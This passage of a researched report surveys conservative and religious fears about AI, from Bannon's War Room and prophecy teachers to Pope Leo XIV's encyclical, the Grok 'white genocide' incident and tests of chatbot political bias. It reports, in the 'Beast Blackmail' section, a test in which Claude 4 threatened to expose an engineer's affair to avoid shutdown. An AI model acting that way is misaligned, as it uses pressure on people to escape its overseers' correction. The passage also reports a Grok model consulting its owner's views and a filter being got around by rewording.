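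Allen has a practical reason for distancing himself from the fringe. He told Hearts of Oak that false alarms such as "there's nanobots in the vaccine" come to nothing, and that people then fail to notice the slower merging of humans and machines. He does not distance himself very far, though. In the same interview he dismissed many claims about COVID-19 vaccines as "hooey", but he also called the mRNA vaccines an early sign of transhumanism and said that the damage they had done was beyond argument.

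Jones has told at least two different stories about AI. Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots* (2017) describes an episode of Jones's show with Cernovich as guest. One of the two men said that "the computer is already warring humans against each other with the race narrative". In this story, a rogue AI stirs up hatred to gain full control of humanity. This is much closer to a fear of mass persuasion than anything Bannon says. Blaming an AI also lets listeners avoid asking which people might have had their own reasons to stir up racial conflict.

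By June 2026 Jones was blaming "globalists", his name for a supposed international elite. Media Matters quotes him as saying of AI that they were "deploying it to replace us". He also complained that the United States had no controls on AI and was not studying its effects, although he said data already showed young people becoming depressed and less intelligent. Someone who rejected his claims about globalists could still want those studies.

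The line between the fringe and *War Room* is also less clear than Allen's description suggests. In May 2026, nearly nine years after appearing with Jones, Cernovich warned in a video that data centers would allow "cradle to the grave surveillance". *War Room* played the video, and Bannon called it "100% correct".

Other conservative broadcasters fear AI without suspecting a plot, or defend it by casting suspicion on its critics. In a segment summarised by Blaze Media (2025), the radio host Glenn Beck said AI would progress from narrow tools to human-level intelligence to superintelligence, and that the last step could happen overnight. Safety researchers disagree about the speed but would recognise the sequence. In June 2026 Beck nevertheless told opponents of data centers that they were wrong, arguing that the alternative was an all-powerful Chinese AI. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former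 deputy director of the FBI, called environmental criticism of data centers "an op", meaning a covert operation to influence the public. A distrustful listener could therefore hear one programme claim that elites are forcing AI on the country and another claim that the opposition to it is fake.

### The 2025 National Conservatism Conference

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is an annual gathering of politicians, officials and intellectuals on the American nationalist right. Discussions of technology at earlier conferences dealt with censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). At the September 2025 conference, the main subject was AI. Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, published by the technology site The Verge, reported that nearly half the panels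 were explicitly about technology and that almost all the speakers were deeply suspicious of the industry.

They differed over what to do. Some wanted to use AI, while others said further development would be "civilizational suicide". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war against AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said in a speech that transhumanism "rejects the common man's worth". His office's *ICYMI* (2025) summarises the speech as a warning about power in the hands of a small elite. Michael Toscano, who directs a family policy initiative on technology, objected to the argument that the United States must beat China whatever the consequences. He also suggested an alliance with labour unions, an idea that Nguyen described as formerly heretical at such an event.

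Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute opened the conference by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". But in the same speech, which Blaze Media quotes, she also told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch" and called for domestic AI development. She accepts AI as a tool that helps people but rejects it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft.

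The Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference* describes Bannon's closing remarks, which covered China, Iran, Big Tech and tariffs, so AI was only part of one of the four themes. He said that AI might have "tremendous upsides" but that nobody understood the downside, which he called a "bottomless pit". He doubted that people in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States. He said he did not want them "making decisions for the American people", and the audience burst into applause.

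Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, was the most prominent defender of AI. He compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. When Miller attacked the industry as hostile to everything the conference stood for, Sankar partly agreed, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in human-level AI. But he argued that AI could be a tool for enterprising Americans and need not lead to a transhumanist future.

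That is close to Bovard's position. They disagree more about who should lead. Bovard told Stokes that she did not want Thiel, who co-founded Sankar's company, to lead her coalition, because he did not share her values.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, also spoke in favour of the technology. He told Nguyen that conservatives' anger came from a belief, which he thought had long been accurate, that technology companies were colluding to silence them. This complaint is about censorship rather than persuasion by a machine, but it prepares people to believe that a chatbot's owner would slant its answers. Ball thought conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

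The applause shows the mood of a few hundred politically active people in a Washington hotel. Better evidence about ordinary voters comes from a Pew Research survey, cited by Salon in 2025, which found that 56 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats were more concerned about AI regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. The figures do not show whether that concern was about jobs, children, religion or manipulation.

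### Where safety researchers agree and differ

Bannon and many safety researchers both fear that a few companies will gain enormous power and that humans will lose control of what those companies build. They differ most over intent. As Stokes summarises it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that an AI will keep improving itself until it no longer needs humanity, then wipe people out, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In this account, the AI has no malice and its makers do not want the result. Bannon, by contrast, portrays technology leaders as knowingly seeking eternal life and power at everyone else's expense.

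Persuasion researchers also put less weight on intent. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. *Risks from AI persuasion* points to ordinary commercial demand, including an advertising industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Allen is closer to the researchers than to Bannon on this point. "It's not a conspiracy, or at least as far as I can tell," he told Hearts of Oak, because too many parties are involved and they are too busy fighting one another. He called it "worse than a conspiracy" because if someone destroyed the World Economic Forum, the work would continue in Silicon Valley, and if someone destroyed both, it would continue in China. A safety researcher worried about an AI race could agree with almost all of this, but would more likely blame the race on competition than on a lust for power in human nature,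 as Allen does.

The people promoting *Dark Aeon* were less careful than Allen, who denied that there was a plot. In an endorsement on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, the writer James Poulos says that the dizzying pace of technology is "part of the plan" of those who want to replace humanity. The podcast's introduction to the interview promised to identify the main actors in a "frightening plan". Some of Allen's audience may therefore have come away believing in a plot.

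*War Room* also moves easily between blaming people and blaming machines. In *Episode 5284*, from April 2026, Allen described a new Anthropic model first as "the ultimate cyber weapon" and then as a "non-human mind" that excels at hacking. Unlike a weapon, a mind might act without anyone using it. Bannon said the model "taught itself how to do this", which leaves out the company that trained it. Zhao and colleagues' survey suggests that many listeners can accept both stories.

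Researchers have since examined in detail the kind of manipulation Allen described in 2023. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns that AI now lets influence campaigns reach unprecedented scale and precision. Its proposed remedies include tools to detect coordinated accounts, standard tests of how persuasive a model is, and an observatory backed by the United Nations. Allen offered no definite answers, but he recommended faith and a stubborn habit of saying no, which he thought people had practised during the pandemic. Many of his listeners would see an international body that monitors online influence as another part of the system they were supposed to refuse.

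Bannon now wants the government to act. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that at a Washington event in September 2026 he preferred executive action by Trump to legislation, which he said would take a while. Listeners who trust Trump and distrust Congress may find this easier to accept, but the next president would inherit any powers it created. Allen had warned in 2023 that his own side would also use digital controls against its opponents if it returned to power.

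## Religious warnings, from demonic chatbots to a papal encyclical

Some Christian preachers and writers mean it literally when they call AI demonic, whereas listeners can take Steve Bannon's statement that "we are summoning the demon" as a figure of speech. Some expect AI to serve the tyranny foretold in the Book of Revelation. A milder complaint is that chatbots deceive people because of who programs them. Religious leaders backed by large institutions have also warned about AI, mostly about companies, governments and machines that nobody can control. In *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai describes those who think AI is demonic as a growing subset of Christians, but gives no figures. The article also says that evangelicals have broadly begun to embrace AI.

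### The image that speaks

The end-times warnings rest mainly on chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. In it, one beast rises from the sea and another from the earth. The second performs signs, makes the world worship the first, and gives breath to an image of it. The image can then speak, and has everyone killed who refuses to worship it. Everyone must also receive a mark on the right hand or forehead, and no one can buy or sell without it.

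The conventional explanation places the chapter in its Roman setting. Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?* (2020) gives the usual date of about 95 AD, which would make Revelation partly a response to the emperor Domitian's cruelties. The book was meant to encourage seven churches in what is now western Turkey. Prophecy teachers instead read the chapter as a forecast, and they think AI has solved the old puzzle of how an image could talk.

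Calvary Hanford, a church in California, teaches that nothing could fulfil the passage "until very recently" and that AI now "fits the bill". Ferguson (2025), a pastor who blogs about prophecy, argues from the Greek that the word for image, *eikōn*, suggests a visible thing that mimics life, and that the word for breath, *pneuma*, evokes artificial life or intelligence. He asks whether the passage might be a glimpse of an AI that influences people and enforces allegiance. In the July 2026 sermon *Technology and the Christian 6*, Jueckstock (2026) also identified AI with the beast and its speaking image. But after tracing the history of computing up to large language models, Jueckstock concluded that AI is an idol without the breath of life, which seems to count against that identification.

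These teachers also disagree about AI's role in the prophecy. Learn Bible Prophecy's *Will AI Power the Mark of the Beast System?* (2025) says that AI cannot be the Antichrist, who must be a human being with a will and moral responsibility, but that it will almost certainly be one of his most powerful tools. The Christian publisher Harrison House, in *Will AI Usher In the Beast System?*, calls the technology a throne built for "something ancient to sit on". Both describe AI as something another being would use, much as Joe Allen, in secular terms, fears that the authorities could use digital money to cut off anyone they dislike.

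The image in Revelation mostly coerces people, threatening them with death, while the mark threatens them with hunger. *AI Prophets*, by the prophecy writer Hawkins (2026), expresses a fear of something closer to persuasion. It compares AI to the oracle at Delphi and the astrologers of Babylon, whom kings consulted voluntarily for guidance. A chatbot could gain influence in the same way, because people bring it their questions and may trust the replies.

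Some religious warnings cite AI safety research. Calvary Hanford's *Prophecy Update #826*, subtitled "Beast Blackmail", quotes a news report that Anthropic's Claude 4, facing shutdown, threatened to expose an engineer's extramarital affair. Anthropic had made up the engineer and the affair for a test, but the update says that "one engineer faced that very issue". The result is good evidence that a model may threaten people to avoid being shut down, which worries safety researchers too, but it doesn't support the prophecy's claims about worship, the mark of the beast or the Antichrist.

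### Demons in the conversation

Other writers think demons are already speaking through chatbots. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) recounts how the conservative Christian author Rod Dreher, who calls chatbots a conduit for demons, examined a YouTube video in 2023. In it, a man's son asks a chatbot whether it is a disembodied spirit. The chatbot eventually says that it is a demon, though a nice one, and that its father is Satan.

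The son brought up spirits first. Chatbots often go along with what a user suggests and can play almost any character, so this one might well have given the same answer with no demon involved. One could check this by asking it, in the same leading way, whether it was an angel or a dead relative. If it said yes to those too, its confession would be very weak evidence of a demon. A believer could reply that demons lie, but then no answer from the chatbot could count against the theory.

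Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* cites a better-known case as evidence of malevolent AI. In 2023, during a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Unlike the user in the demon case, Roose had not asked for this. The conversation showed that Microsoft had released a chatbot whose behaviour it could not predict, which is disturbing even without a supernatural cause.

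Religious critics can also treat an AI's refusals as evidence of demonic influence. Zack Duncan, a Christian author whom Al-Sibai quotes, asked Microsoft's image generator for biblical scenes in which Satan is defeated. The results were cartoonish or strange, and Duncan suspected that the AI was "minimizing the 'bad PR' for Satan". Al-Sibai attributes the results to filters the company had put on satanic imagery. Duncan's own experience supports this, because he could get around the problem by changing his wording, which would work against a keyword filter but presumably not against a demon protecting Satan's reputation.

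Tim Suffield, an English pastor, bases his warning on theology rather than odd chatbot outputs. He argues that the world is full of spiritual powers, most of them apparently in rebellion against God, and asks, "If the air is full of demons who hate you, why wouldn't AI be?" The argument would apply equally to a telephone or a library, so it gives no particular reason to fear chatbots. Faithroot's *AI and demons* (2023) objects on Christian grounds. It points out that human beings are spiritual, yet Jesus distinguished most people from those under a specific demonic influence. Moving straight from "everything is spiritual" to "it is probably demonic" risks denying that anything else is spiritual.

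Flattery is the most interesting item on the list because chatbots really do flatter people. An article in the Church Times says that designers made AIs to flatter their readers. It retells the story of a bereaved father who wrote his son's obituary with ChatGPT and found the result beautiful but frightening, as if the program had read his heart. The writer asks whether it matters if there are really demons in these machines, and answers that the question may be useful because it could help people who already believe in supernatural beings recognise that some of those beings are malevolent deceivers.

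Seen & Unseen, a Christian site, makes a similar comparison using Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who described pagan religion as a vast system of demonic deception. Augustine's demons worked through false miracles, dreams and theatre rather than physical force. Chatbots also use no force, but they can produce authoritative-sounding essays full of falsehoods and offer companionship that sometimes ends in self-harm. A reader can accept the comparison, and its sensible advice to resist the illusion, without believing in demons. But it would be a mistake to infer an evil will from the resemblance.

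Some religious writers worry more about the fear itself. *Unholy Ghost in the Machine?*, a conservative Catholic article in Crisis Magazine, reports Fr. Reehil's view that obsession with the demonic is harmful because someone who lives in constant anxiety about demons has handed them a victory.

### Blaming the programmers

The milder claim does not involve spirits. In *Why the Explosion of Artificial Intelligence Should Have Christians on Guard*, Hallowell (2023), an editor at the Christian news site Faithwire, collected the views of several evangelical figures for the site. Alex McFarland, who defends Christian belief professionally, said that technology is "generally amoral" and that its effects depend on how people use it. He was worried because so much of the code behind the internet comes "from the souls and minds of Silicon Valley liberals".

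The author Jeff Kinley mentioned surveillance and the hacking of human brains, but thought censorship and control of information were more immediate threats. He said an AI could have built-in bias, and people might believe its false narrative because they assume it knows more than they do. They would then trust it over "the people who could be called conspiracy theorists". Kinley's fear is partly about status, since a chatbot that sounds impartial could lead people to side against those whom experts already dismiss.

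Neither man offered evidence beyond the politics of Silicon Valley, but their suspicion is much easier to check than Dreher's because anyone can ask several chatbots the same political questions and compare the answers. In the same article, Albert Mohler, president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, urged Christians to insist that there is "no such thing as a feeling machine", because only human beings are made in God's image.

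Chatbots built by Christians are one possible answer to worries about liberal programmers. The company Gloo, where the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger is head of technology, sells chatbots to Christian ministries and promises that they reflect biblical values. Doug Smith, who writes about screen addiction, rejects this answer in *Should Christians Harness AI Chatbots As a Force For Good?* (2025). He points out that Gloo built its product on models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also notes that Gloo presents its chatbot as one to trust with life's biggest questions, but tells users in a disclaimer to confirm important information elsewhere.

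Smith blames both people and the devil. He calls the leaders of Big Tech "world-dominating deceivers" whose chatbots reflect their creators. When businesses and churches repeat that AI is just another tool, he sees "the prince of the power of the air", a biblical name for Satan, dictating the propaganda. He also cites Matthew 24:24, where Jesus warns of false prophets whose signs and wonders could mislead even God's chosen people. Smith writes that if chatbots don't fulfil this prophecy, whatever does "will rhyme", which leaves no way for the prediction to fail. His practical complaints, about cheating and the loss of critical thinking, do not depend on the prophecy. He wants Christians to stop trying to turn chatbots into a force for good.

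### The evangelical letter to Trump

In 2025 about a dozen prominent evangelical leaders took a far more hopeful view. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* quotes at length from their letter, "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership". Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, invited other religious leaders to sign it. Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God in the United States, signed it.

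The signatories told Trump that he was "the AI President" and that Divine Providence had made him the world's leader to guide AI. They favoured fast progress on AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but they opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines" while no one understands how to keep them under control. This distinction between useful tools and uncontrolled superintelligence is familiar from AI safety, and the signatories added the religious question of what it would mean to create an intelligence greater than our own.

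The letter hardly mentions deception. The closest passage the Post quotes is a hope that the government will stop "nefarious actors" from using AI to harm the American way of life. Its writers feared losing control of the machines more than what chatbots might persuade people to believe.

They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, made up of "people of faith, ethicists, and others" whose main concern was not commercial. Moore told The Christian Post that the council should be non-partisan and independent of lobbyists. It could question whether the country should build something, but its advice alone would not stop a company from building it.

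Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States to innovate faster than any other country, and he warned against repeating the "bad, paranoid policy" that he said had halted nuclear power for 30 years. Two years earlier, in Hallowell's article, he had said it was "the moment to press pause". The statements are compatible if he meant a pause for thought, but a listener who wanted development to stop would think he had retreated from his earlier position.

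### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV went further in May 2026 with his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). He dated it 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour in the industrial age, and presented it on 25 May. In the first sentence, he presents humanity with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and people live together.

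In the encyclical, Leo warns directly that those who "command powerful technological and economic resources" can affect what large numbers of people believe about humanity, the family and even God. He calls this "pure power detached from truth", which may impose its version of the truth openly or subtly. The subtle form would include hidden persuasion and steering by an AI system's owners. The passage describes what powerful people can do, so it is not evidence of how many minds they have changed.

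The New American's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against AI Dominance in First Major Encyclical* quotes much of the rest of Leo's argument. He says that companies, rather than states, often control platforms, data and computing power, and that these companies decide who gets access and what people see. When so few hold this power, he says, it "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight" and leads to new dependencies and manipulations. He adds that AI presented as neutral passes on its designers' stereotypes or "ideological bias". McFarland and Kinley made much the same complaint, but Leo does not limit it to liberals.

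On disinformation, Leo argues that truth is "a common good" that does not belong to the powerful. He wants societies to defend serious journalism, check facts and make content-selection systems transparent. He also wants people to learn when not to use AI.

Leo sees dependence on AI as both personal and political. A chatbot can imitate language and simulate sympathy, but it has no moral conscience. At the encyclical's presentation, he warned that the technology could weaken human relationships and critical thinking, the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) reported in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Whole societies also come to depend on the firms that own the infrastructure. Someone who never talks to a chatbot can still be refused a loan by an automated system that, in Leo's words, knows nothing of "compassion, mercy, forgiveness".

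*Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) quotes his harshest phrase in its headline, but Leo does not reject the technology. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* accurately presented the encyclical as a call for regulation, but Leo also writes that "merely regulating it is insufficient" and that AI must be "disarmed". By this he means taking it out of the military and commercial race for dominance, freeing it from monopolies, and denying that technical power brings a right to govern.

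Some of Leo's demands are fairly concrete. He says employers who automate should take verifiable measures to protect jobs and retrain workers, and that politics must be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) quotes him defending a slower pace as "responsible care for the human family". He also says that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. Religion News Service read this as a reference to companies such as Anthropic, which writes a "constitution" of principles for its models.

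### Discernment and regulation

The popular warnings and the institutional ones differ on almost every point of comparison.

| Warning | Who is to blame | Evidence offered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-times teachers | Satan and a future Antichrist, with AI as a tool | Revelation 13 and news about AI | Trust in God |
| Writers who compare chatbots to demons | Demons, literally or by analogy | Strange replies, refusals, flattery | Resisting the illusion |
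| Doug Smith | Technology companies, with the devil behind them | The companies' record, scripture | Giving up chatbots |
| The evangelical letter | Hostile users of AI; uncontrollable machines | The prospect of AI smarter than humans | An advisory council |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Those who control AI and its infrastructure | Concentrated control of data and computing | Political limits, transparency, education |

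A Christian could follow several of these remedies at once, and Leo himself combines personal restraint with political action, but the remedies protect different people. Abstaining from chatbots keeps one person away from their flattery but does not help that person's neighbours or a loan applicant rejected by an automated system. A law could regulate the lender, but it could not make people wiser about which voices to trust or protect them from the demons that some of these warnings describe.

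Belief in prophecy can also weaken the case for legislation. Harrison House tells readers that the most extreme technological developments will happen only if God allows them, to fulfil purposes he has already set out. On that view, people have little reason to ask Congress to prevent them. International rules may even look like part of the danger. Amazing Facts' *A New Pope & the Final Events of Prophecy*, which is not about AI, says the new pope's drive for Christian unity mirrors Revelation's warning of a power that will unite the world under false religious authority. It would be hard to persuade readers who accept this to support global oversight that the pope endorses.

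### How distrustful religious media received the encyclical

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter. One of the speakers beside him was Christopher Olah, an atheist who co-founded Anthropic and leads its research into what happens inside AI models. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including his own, faces commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for outside critics to tell the companies when they are failing.

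Olah also said that developers grow AI models instead of designing every part, and that a model is "a little like bringing a fictional character to life". This offers an ordinary explanation for Dreher's demon, which may have been a character the model took on in response to the conversation. But Olah added that his team keeps finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things, including internal states that function like fear and grief, and that he did not know what they meant. Someone who already suspects that there is a spirit in the machine could take his remarks as an admission that there is one.

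Some Catholic critics objected to the pope's association with the AI industry. LifeSiteNews' *Atheist AI executive helps present Pope Leo's new encyclical* (2026) accused Olah of having "actively militated against Christianity". It cited two social media posts, one from 2010 sharing a protest against Pope Benedict XVI's visit to Britain and one from 2011 sharing an article that called for charges against him. Olah, who was 33 at the launch, was a teenager when he posted them. InfoVaticana's *The founder of Anthropic will participate in the presentation* (2026) noted that Anthropic's talk of "human-centered" AI closely resembled the Vatican's language, and said this was "no coincidence". It pointed to years of public contact, including an ethics statement that Microsoft and IBM signed with a Vatican academy in 2020. InfoVaticana's main fear was that the Church would start to sound like the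 technology industry.

Nuntiatoria's *Magnifica Humanitas and the Crisis of Method* (2026), from a small traditionalist group called the Old Roman Apostolate, presents a theological objection to the encyclical. The group's archbishop complains that the encyclical makes the roots of evil look "primarily structural rather than spiritual". He sees the crisis as humanity's separation from God, which rules on data and computing power cannot repair. Nuntiatoria adds that Joseph Strickland, the former bishop of Tyler, Texas, reached the same judgment, and calls the agreement "exact". The sentences it quotes from the two men are nearly identical, so they look more like one shared text than two independent opinions.

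The reception was mixed, even among people suspicious of Rome or of this pope. OnePeterFive's traditionalist *A Magnanimous Note of Gratitude to Pope Leo XIV* welcomed the encyclical for its theology. *Pope Leo XIV Compares Threat of AI to Biblical Tower of Babel* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, reported it as ordinary news. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas* praised its attack on transhumanism, especially the line that human limitations "are not defects to be eliminated". The evangelical theologian Leonardo De Chirico, quoted in the Anglican Church League's *"Magnifica Humanitas". The Chart of Roman Catholic Humanism and Its Theological Problems* (2026), rejected the pope's theology and noted that the text mentions the cross only once. He still thought that everyone concerned about rule by AI should hear the pope's voice.

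The New American, a magazine associated with the anti-communist John Birch Society, was enthusiastic about the encyclical but blamed different people. Its article begins with "globalist overlords" who are betting on AI to make a "planetary prison" possible. The passages it quotes from Leo refer to "major economic and technological actors", which describes large companies without suggesting a plot. According to LifeSiteNews, a cardinal at the launch said the encyclical counts the founding of the United Nations among examples of human magnificence, a point that The New American's readers might have disliked and that its article leaves out.

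The Trumpet, a magazine of the Philadelphia Church of God, turned the pope's warning against him. Its article *Catholic Church* quotes the passage about power detached from truth and asks whether the Catholic Church hasn't done exactly that for centuries. It reads Revelation 13 and 17 as a prophecy that the Church will again control European governments. It also suggests that the Vatican could get Anthropic to hold back critical developments from the US government while presenting European governments as trustworthy. The only documented fact it offers in support is that Anthropic had restricted the Pentagon's use of some of its models, and the rest comes from prophecy. A second article, *Pope Leo Calls for Church-Tech Ethics Partnership*, cites Olah's appeal to share AI's gains globally and suggests that the Vatican may end up controlling AI.

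## Grok and the fear of chatbots that serve their owners

In 2023, the evangelical writers Alex McFarland and Jeff Kinley warned that programmers could slant a chatbot's answers, but they gave no example. A clear example came in May 2025, though it was slanted in the opposite direction from the one they had feared.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of Musk's social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, and Grok gave them and then a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa, according to an Associated Press report in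 Newsday (2025). Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims, and the Trump administration had just admitted a small group of white South Africans as refugees. The South African government strongly denies that there is a genocide.

Nearly two days after the change, xAI said an employee, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its "core values". The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

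Grok's most often quoted statement was that it had instructions to accept the genocide story as real. This is weak evidence that it did, because chatbots sometimes invent such details. Golbeck argued more convincingly that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, which suggested that somebody had told it what to say.

xAI had also blamed an employee in February 2025, after somebody instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. Many people found a second rogue employee hard to believe. But the company's explanation is alarming even if it is true, because it means that one person could change what Grok told the public in the middle of the night.

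### Three ways to steer a chatbot

The quickest way for a company to change its chatbot's behavior is to edit the system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally don't see. The prompt sets the model's role and what it should avoid, so a few added sentences affect every conversation. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters worried about superintelligence, describes how Google's Gemini image generator produced black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt included an instruction to depict different genders and ethnicities. The same passage included an instruction not to reveal the guidelines.

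Training a slant into a model is slower than writing it into the system prompt, and harder to detect because the slant would not appear there. A company first chooses the texts the model learns from. It then writes down the values it wants, in a document often called a model spec, and people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of sample questions with good and bad answers. The company trains the model on these for weeks or months, until it follows the values without a reminder.

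Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an owner can influence them by favouring or excluding certain pages. A chatbot can also seek out its owner's views without being told to. In July 2025 xAI admitted, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject "to align itself with the company". xAI treated this as a fault and changed the prompt.

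The May incident shows that distrustful audiences are partly right. An owner, or an insider with the right access, can make a chatbot promote a political claim to people who have not asked about it. Users caught this attempt within a day because it was so crude. They might never have noticed an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa and merely favoured some sources over others.

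That does not show how many people's views a careful owner could change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which hidden steering moved opinion by about one percentage point.

### "Woke AI" and the executive order

Conservative media usually accuse chatbots of leaning left. A critic quoted by Fox News said they rely disproportionately on left-wing media, and called for AI to be a neutral tool and not "a weapon used to advance a narrow political agenda". He praised Grok for letting users see its sources.

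Jon Stokes gives a more careful version of the complaint in Blaze Media. He thinks chatbots are "woke" mainly because of the final stage of training, when companies give them a personality and a set of values. He calls the disputes over this stage "canon debates", like old arguments about which books belong in a library or a scripture. His best evidence is a paper in which OpenAI says its procedure fitted a model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" and not to human values in general. Stokes is guessing when he adds that these people are probably in their twenties and share a controversial morality, but his main question, who chose them and on what grounds, applies whatever their politics.

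President Trump took up the complaint in July 2025 with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a dogma that distorts answers. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

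The order covers only the models the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also allows developers to build in political judgments if users can easily find out. Developers can meet this condition by disclosing their system prompts or other documents.

Officials have since weakened the order but kept it. In the December 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to write the two principles into any new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies to match by March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model and its known risks, but asking to see the system prompt is optional. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In *White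 House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets sellers evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, introduced its own contract clause on 19 October 2026. An earlier draft had banned "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause calls only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. GSA has yet to put the clause through formal rulemaking. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with the order was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

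The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" describes what Grok produced in May 2025 well, but it could also describe much else. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to reject whatever they disliked. Someone who worries about governments using AI to shape opinion has reason to share that fear, since a company that wants federal contracts may adjust its chatbot to please whoever is in office.

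### How far chatbots lean

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in the Washington Post in June, describes a test of six models. Each model answered a set of political questions in no more than 30 words, and a reporter judged whether the answers contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

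Even two chatbots sold as alternatives to "woke" AI leaned left more often than right. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, was supposedly "built with Christian values and conservative principles", yet it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab presumably did not want this, so a left-leaning answer is poor evidence that a chatbot's owner intended it. Owners may also find a slant hard to remove.

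The test probably exaggerated the slant. A critic repeated it with two of the models for an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. He argued that 30 words leave little room for a second opinion. He also objected that some questions assigned fringe positions to the right, such as using the US military to conquer territory for resources. He removed these features one after another and had AI models score the answers.

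| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A milder lean remained under the last set of conditions. The critic's scoring placed 67 percent of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre overall, though only about one in ten was solidly left. For Claude, 16 percent were left of centre and 81 percent were even-handed. An answer can mention both sides and still lean towards one, which the Post's method would miss.

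The critic suggests several causes that don't involve a plan to persuade anyone. Models learn to defer to experts, whose views on subjects such as climate change and vaccines sound liberal in American politics. They also learn from texts from all over the world, and in many countries even conservatives support public health care. He accepts part of the conservative complaint, since most developers live among liberals and may not notice a lean they share.

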